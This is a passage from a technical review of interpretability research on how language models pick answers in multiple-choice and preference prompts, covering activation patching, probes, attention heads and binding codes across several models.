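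Researchers can instead train a subspace for its effect on the answer. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) did this for the slot of the correct option. Their donor prompts could change both the slot and the letters. If the donor's answer is the second option, labelled "R", and the recipient uses the letters A to D, copying the slot should produce "B" and copying the letter should produce "R".

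When researchers copied only a trained 16-dimensional subspace in Gemma-2-2B, 77% of the answers matched the prediction for the slot on average across layers, and 93% did in the best layer. Copying the whole vector gave 44% and 77%, because it moved the letter along with the slot. A small subspace can therefore control the answer's slot without controlling its letter, if researchers train it for that purpose.

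These experiments patched the final token and the label of the correct option, but not the line break after the last option. In Gemma, the slot first had its effect at that label and then, in later layers, at the final token. The effect at the label is not evidence of an early decision, because the label comes before its option's text and its vector generally can't record that the option is correct. The vector can record the label's position in the list, such as second, and the researchers supplied the rest by choosing to patch the correct option's label.

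The effect at the final token is more useful because it suggests that the slot reaches the answer position before the model converts it into a letter. However, Wong and colleagues' slot probes fail near the answer in their models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries to the same benchmark did substantially better with nonlinear methods, so even a good linear subspace may miss part of the signal.

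Alternatively, the winner signal could be a by-product, part of a summary of the whole list that the network holds after the last option but doesn't use later. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a related problem in models that write out their reasoning, where a probe for the final answer can instead pick up an answer that the model is about to mention. At the opening bracket, the final answer and the answer about to be mentioned are the same, but at the line break the next token is part of the fixed prompt, so this problem doesn't explain why the winner is readable there.

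A probe can also mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a probe's direction from the residual stream changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. The study also split the activations into 16,384 features. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe changed behaviour on 6.8% of statements. Removing 16 that were both aligned with the probe and influential on the output changed it on 12.1%, so the features most aligned with a probe are not always the ones that affect behaviour most.

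The choice might also be spread over several positions, so that changing one leaves the rest intact. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) reports an extreme case in Llama-3.2-3B. The prompts gave five examples of a task, such as putting words in capitals, followed by a new word. Probes at the last example identified the task perfectly, but replacing the vector at that position never made the model switch to another task. Replacing the vectors at all the examples succeeded in up to 96% of trials for one pair of tasks, but the average over 56 pairs was only 16.7%.

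*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports a closer parallel in a model that answers questions about images. Copying the whole vector at any single token between the one that names a shape and the colon before the answer changed nothing. Copying it at the colon redirected the model's choice in up to 78.6% of cases. The size of the patched subspace can't explain why the earlier patches failed, because each one replaced the whole vector.

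Wong and colleagues measured a logit and would have detected a partial shift, so they probably did not miss a weak effect at the line break, where they found none. A flip rate can miss such an effect. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), one patch produced the predicted answer in only 1 of 80 pairs but still shifted the scores towards it.

Direct reading from the options seems the best explanation, because it accounts for both the strong effect at the options' own line breaks and the weak effect after the last option. The by-product explanation is compatible with it, since a network that reads the options directly would not need the early winner signal. The main missing experiment is a whole-vector patch at the last line break in the contents-swapped prompts. If this patch moved the answer where patching the winner subspace did not, other directions at that token would matter. If it also failed,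 the answer position would probably be getting its information from elsewhere. The fairest test would use questions where neither changed option comes last, because otherwise the last line break also holds the evaluation of a changed option.

### From correctness to preference

A model can recognise a correct answer without comparing it with the other options. "White" is correct whatever the other three colours are, so at the answer position the model only has to find the option marked as correct. Such a mark can't settle a choice between two acceptable tasks. The model should choose the organising tips over the bribery request but the romantic comedy over the organising tips, so it has to compare how good the two tasks in each pair are. Most of these multiple-choice questions don't require that comparison.

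The results therefore support the claim that a model stores evaluations at the options more than they support any particular account of how it compares them. They also don't show that the evaluations are graded, because a simple mark for "correct" would produce the same pattern of patching scores.

Some questions with a known answer still require a comparison, such as "Which of these numbers is largest?" with the options 12, 31, 58 and 40. At the line break after 31, the model has not yet processed 58 or 40, so it can't determine whether 31 is the largest. Patching each option's line break would show whether the model stores a size for each number and compares them at the end, or keeps track of the largest number so far as it goes through the list.

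The patching method is also well suited to studying preferences. The corresponding experiment on Gemma would swap two tasks' natural values, as proposed earlier, instead of adding fixed amounts as Gilg and colleagues did. In Llama, the ordinary difference in correctness was enough to recover most of the donor's answer logit, which makes a similar result for preferences more plausible but doesn't establish it.

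The order of slot and letter may transfer too. Gemma's end-of-turn state still flipped most choices after the researchers renamed the labels, which is consistent with a signal for the option's slot rather than its letter.

However, patching the token just after the last option has different effects in the two settings. In Gemma's preference prompts, this is the end-of-turn token, and replacing its vector flips more than half of the choices. In the multiple-choice prompts, it is a line break, and patching the winner signal there does almost nothing. The two experiments use different models and prompts, but they also use different patches. The Gemma patch copies the whole vector, while the multiple-choice patch copies at most four dimensions. Patching only a winner probe's subspace at Gemma's end-of-turn token would show how much of the difference comes from the patching method.

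## Attention heads that carry the choice to the answer

Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time, so only attention heads can move information from the option tokens to the answer position. A head could move the options' content, their values, or just the position of the winning option. Identifying these heads and what makes them attend to one option rather than another would help researchers locate the comparison.

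A head computes a query vector q at the position that reads and a key vector k at every position it can read from. Apart from a scaling constant, the attention weights are

a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σ (over all m ≤ i) exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

A head can attend to the better option because that option's key marks it as good, in which case the head itself can compare the options. It can also do so because its query already specifies which option to read, in which case earlier layers determined the choice.

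### Letter heads and content gatherers

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues looked for such heads in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads. They used questions from six topics of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions with four lettered options. Naming the letter of an option is a separate skill from judging the option. Across the full benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla named the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, but scored 32% when tested on the text of the answers. The 70-billion version scored 68% on letters and 65% on text.

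Lieberum and colleagues first measured each component's direct effect, meaning how much its own output raises the correct letter's logit above the average of the four letters. Together, 32 heads and 13 feed-forward blocks supplied 80% of the total positive effect. Some of these heads, which the researchers call correct letter heads, attend from the last token to the label of the correct option and copy its letter to the output.

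A label's key generally can't indicate that its option is correct, so the query has to supply that information. The exception would be if each label's key contained the number of wrong options before it, or indicated that the right one had already appeared. If B is correct, label B follows one wrong option, label A follows none, and C and D come after the correct answer, so a head could find B from the keys alone. The measurements mostly rule this out, because the keys identified the correct letter only in combination with a query specific to the question. One head in layer 30 may still use a version of this scheme.

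Lieberum and colleagues then used path patching to trace what shapes those queries, and found the strongest effect at head 18 in layer 24. This head and two others, which they named content gatherers, attend from the last token to the final tokens of the correct option's text. The content gatherers sometimes divide their attention between several options, which may reflect uncertainty about the answer.

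The researchers describe this part of the analysis as preliminary, and it does not establish how a content gatherer finds the right option. They speculate that the head's query contains a compressed version of the question, which the head matches against the content of each option. If so, the model evaluates the options late, inside the attention step. Alternatively, the options' keys could already encode whether each option is correct, as in the stored-values account.

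### A score in the keys

The decision heads that Sun and colleagues found in smaller models resemble content gatherers, because they attend to the line break that ends an option. Sun and colleagues approximate a head's attention score for option j as

score(j) = (u_q · r_last) × c × (u_k · rⱼ)

where r_last and rⱼ are the residual streams at the last token and at the end of option j, u_q and u_k are fixed directions, and c is a constant. The first two factors are the same for every option. They affect how sharply the head concentrates its attention, but only the last factor affects which option gets the most.

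If Gemma had such a head and the last factor were a task's utility, the romantic comedy (1.99) and the organising tips (1.28) would differ by 0.71. The comedy would receive 67% of the attention on the two tasks if the common factor were 1, and 97% if it were 5. At 5, the head would pass on almost no information about the tips.

Sun and colleagues also changed the scores at the options' tokens by placing a persuasive passage before the options. They traced the change to heads in lower layers that attend to the passage's keywords. An option's score can therefore depend on earlier context, as Gemma's preferences do when the prompt says "you adore cheese".

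In one of their tasks, which comes close to a preference, the model had to select the best of four web documents for a search query. The researchers then added an instruction to one document that urged the model to pick it. In Llama-3-8B, restoring one head's original output raised the probability of the original selection by 32 percentage points. Restoring the next most influential head's output raised it by 12. However, the prompt gives the full documents first and then a short list of choices. The tokens in that list could already hold the result of a comparison between all four documents, rather than a separate value for each, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

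Two results for Qwen3-4B show that tests of single heads can easily understate an effect. On the factual questions, restoring one of two heads in layer 24 raised the probability of the correct answer by 28 points and restoring the other raised it by 36, but restoring both raised it by 80, more than the sum. Another test copied a head's output from a prompt with enough evidence to answer into one without enough. This flipped only 6% of answers, but it halved the logit lead of "cannot be determined" from 22.8 to 11.5.

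### Options before the question

An option's tokens can hold a mark of correctness only if the question comes first. The forum post *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that such marks can't be the main way models answer. In some questions, whether an option is correct depends on the other options. If a prompt asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the first hand can't be scored until the second appears. Cyclic preferences would pose the same problem.

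The post's experiment moves the question to after the options. The author looked for pairs of a Llama 3 model and a question type with at least 90% accuracy in both formats, and analysed three:

| Model | Questions |
|---|---|
| 70B, instruction-tuned | School science questions from ARC-Easy |
| 3B, instruction-tuned | Which word fits a definition |
| 3B, base | Which option is a given word |

For each format, the author listed the heads that together account for 80% of the direct effect on the correct answer. The two lists had the same heads at the top in the same order, and very few heads appeared in only one list. The post gives no figure for the overlap.

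When the options come before the question, their tokens can hold only content, so the models have to work out which option is correct after reading the question. Their accuracy in this order is enough to show that they can judge options late, from stored content, which makes the late-valuation account of preferences more credible.

The overlap of heads is weaker evidence that they normally do so. Ranking heads by direct effect favours those that write the answer letter, and these would probably be the same wherever the model evaluated the options. Chinchilla's most important content-gathering head had a small direct effect and influenced the answer mainly through other heads. The author acknowledges that a mechanism based on correctness marks could work through indirect effects or through the same heads.

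The 90% threshold also selects the cases in which late evaluation works well. In other cases, moving the question sometimes hurt performance a lot. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 92% to 55% on one type of question, and the instruction-tuned 70B model fell from 81% to 44% on one type. But moving the question raised the instruction-tuned 8B model from 42% to 75% on one type.

Wong and colleagues changed Llama-3.2-3B's answers with patches that altered how correct each option appeared at its line break, which is hard to explain if the model never uses such evaluations. The two results are compatible if the model uses stored evaluations when it has them and matches content to the question when it doesn't. One head could do both, because its attention depends on both the query and the key. When the question comes first, the key could encode "correct" and the query could match any option marked correct.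 When the question comes last, the key could encode "white" and the query could match that colour. Repeating the patch on prompts with the options first would test this, since patching the correctness direction should then have no effect.

Moving the instruction in Gemma's preference prompts would be less informative, because the network can represent a request for help with bribery as bad before the instruction to choose appears. A closer equivalent would be to place "you adore cheese" after both tasks, so that the option tokens could not reflect it. If Gemma's choices still followed the statement, the network would have to adjust the values at tokens after the tasks. Researchers could then compare the heads involved with those used in the usual order, including heads with only indirect effects.

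### The slot first and the letter later

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* locates the selection at the last token in OLMo-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The experiments patch activations from a donor prompt into a recipient prompt that asks the same question but has the correct text in a different slot. In OLMo, which has 32 layers, patching the last token's residual stream below layer 24 left the predicted letter unchanged, while patching it from layer 24 upward produced the donor's letter. The researchers traced this effect to the attention block of layer 24 and, on one dataset, to a single head. In each model, one to three middle layers play this role.

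Patches below layer 24 don't change the recipient's answer, even at layer 23, where the patch gives the heads of layer 24 the donor's query but leaves the recipient's keys in place. The query therefore can't already contain the winning option's slot. Information at earlier positions must determine the selection. That information could be separate evaluations at the options or the result of a comparison, stored at a token after them.

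The chosen letter stands out a few layers later. When the researchers multiplied intermediate states by the network's final matrix to get logits, the logit for OLMo's chosen letter rose most at layers 26 and 29. Only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer had a noticeable effect on any letter. The feed-forward blocks raised the logits of all four letters together, so they did little to separate them.

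Changing the labels separates the two steps more clearly. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, OLMo's intermediate states first favoured letters from A to D, then switched to the right label at layer 29. In another test, the donor used the letters A to D and the recipient the numbers 1 to 4, with the correct text in the same slot. The patch took effect at layer 29 instead of 24. The researchers suggest that layer 24 adds information about the slot and layer 29 adds the symbol at that slot. Wong and colleagues found the same order with probes.

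| Model | Head or layer | Relative depth | What it attends to or brings in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | Layer 24, head 18 | 30% | End of the correct option's text |
| Chinchilla 70B | Layer 40, head 62 | 50% | Label of the correct option |
| Llama-3-8B | Layer 17, head 24 | 53% | Line break after the selected option |
| Gemma-3-12B | Layer 29, head 11 | 60% | Line break after the selected option |
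| OLMo-7B | Layer 24, mainly one head | 75% | Probably the slot of the correct option |
| OLMo-7B | Layer 29 | 91% | Probably the symbol at that slot |

The relative depths vary too much to predict where the corresponding heads would be in another model.

### How an option stays attached to its label

To turn a slot into a letter, the network needs something that connects each label with its text. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), by Feng and Steinhardt, proposes that it adds matching vectors to things that belong together:

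first item = its content + b(n), second item = its content + b′(n)

The number n identifies the pair, and b(n) and b′(n) are the two halves of its binding code. In a list of options, the label "A" and the text "white" might both carry the code for n = 1. The study used simple statements about entities and their attributes, so applying its findings to option lists is an inference.

Random vectors did not work as codes, but vectors between or beyond the real codes often did. The model could tell distant codes apart but had trouble with nearby ones. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that attention heads compare the codes, since the product of a query and a key can measure how well two vectors match.

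*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks and found that the models retrieve items only partly by position. Position codes work well for the first and last items in a list but become unreliable in the middle. The models also use a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word bound to it, and a reflexive mechanism, which points directly to the item.

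A positional code should be reliable in a choice between two tasks because there is no middle item, which fits the evidence for a slot code at Gemma's end-of-turn token. The other two mechanisms, lexical and reflexive codes, fit less well. A lexical code based on the labels should fail when the labels are renamed, and a reflexive code would behave like an identity code.

The split between queries and keys also explains how Variengien and Winsor could transfer a question without its answer. When they patched the last token at middle layers, it supplied the donor's query, and heads in higher layers applied that query to the keys of the recipient's story. Swapping the order of the tasks in a preference prompt can't reveal such a query, because the instruction in both runs is to choose the better task. If the donor's instruction were to choose the worse task, the same patch should make the model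 choose the worse task in the recipient prompt, provided that the network stores the instruction separately from the result.

### Heads that favour a label

A head can change which letter the model writes without carrying any information about the options' quality. For example, Chinchilla has single-letter heads, which mostly attend to one fixed letter whichever answer is correct. Labels alone can also affect performance. In *Option Symbol Matters* (Yang, Jian and Li, 2025), Mistral-7B answered 80% of a set of reading questions correctly when the options were labelled A to D, but only 54% when they were labelled i to iv.

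Yang and colleagues used path patching between prompts that differ only in their labels to find the most influential heads in LLaMA2-7B. These heads were in layers 15 to 25 of 32. The top two attended mainly to the option labels, and one of them gave the most attention to the label the model chose. They conclude that such heads make the model rely too much on labels.

However, a head that correctly copies the winner's letter would also stand out in this test, because only the letter differs between the prompts. The top heads look much like Chinchilla's correct letter heads. Setting the 32 most influential heads to zero raised accuracy in 7 of the 12 combinations of question set and label type and lowered it in 5. The largest gains came with Roman numerals, where the unmodified model was close to guessing.

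In another test, Yang and colleagues estimated each head's average output over many questions and label types, then moved its output on each question further from that average. Accuracy improved in 11 of the 12 combinations. The same heads therefore seem to carry both information about the answer and a bias towards certain labels, and removing them removes both.

In a preference experiment, running each pair in both orders can separate the two. Let d(x, y) be a head's contribution to the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B" when task x comes first. Then

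label or slot bias = [d(x, y) + d(y, x)] / 2

part that follows the task = [d(x, y) − d(y, x)] / 2

If a head contributes +1.4 when the comedy is Task A and −0.2 when it is Task B, its bias is the average, 0.6, and the part that follows the task is half the difference, 0.8. A head that contributes +0.9 in both orders has a bias of 0.9 and carries no information about which task is better. An experiment that used only one order could rank the second head above a head that follows the preference. The part that follows the task might also reflect the task's content rather than its value.

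### Looking for the heads behind a preference

There is little evidence on how individual attention heads contribute to preferences. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* tested individual heads, but the effects were too small to interpret. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* patched the residual stream and found that when the model classifies goals, the answer forms at the last token in layers 20 to 27. This patching does not identify which heads bring the information there.

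*Where's the Plan?* (2026) studied how Gemma-3-27B moves information about a rhyme from the last word of a line to the newline after it. Replacing the output of any single head in layers 27 to 45 had no measurable effect. Replacing the outputs of the five heads that attended most to the last word together produced about three quarters of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream at the best layer. The test used only five pairs of prompts, but it suggests that patching heads one at a time could also miss the transfer of a preference.

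Larger models may use more heads to carry the choice to the answer. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examined how a model's own earlier yes-or-no answer affects its next one. In the smallest instruction-tuned models, the ten most important heads carried the whole effect. They carried 41% to 79% of it in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 28% to 40% in models with 70 to 72 billion. Ten random heads never carried more than 10%. Circuits found in small models may therefore be a poor guide to Qwen-3.5-122B, and perhaps to Gemma-3-27B.

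To find the relevant heads in Gemma, researchers could first test the heads that attend from the end-of-turn token to the two tasks in layers 25 to 28, where transplants begin to work. They could then test the heads in layer 35 that attend to the end-of-turn token. Patching the heads in groups would guard against the problem in the rhyme experiment.

The first group would be more informative. If the donor and recipient prompts differ only in one option's terms, such as a pain rating, and the model chooses a different option in each, researchers could copy the heads' queries, their keys at the options, or the vectors the heads pass on.

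| Copied from the donor | Heads compare scores in the keys | Query already names the winner | Heads collect both options for a later comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries at the end-of-turn token | No change | Flip | No change |
| Keys at the options | Flip | No change | No change |
| Vectors passed on from the options | No change | No change | Flip |

The last column covers both stored values and late valuation, because the vectors the heads pass on could contain either a finished value or just the pain rating. If copying the keys flips the choice, the flip could also come from an early comparison at the second option's tokens. Changing only the first option's terms and then copying only the second option's keys would test for that.
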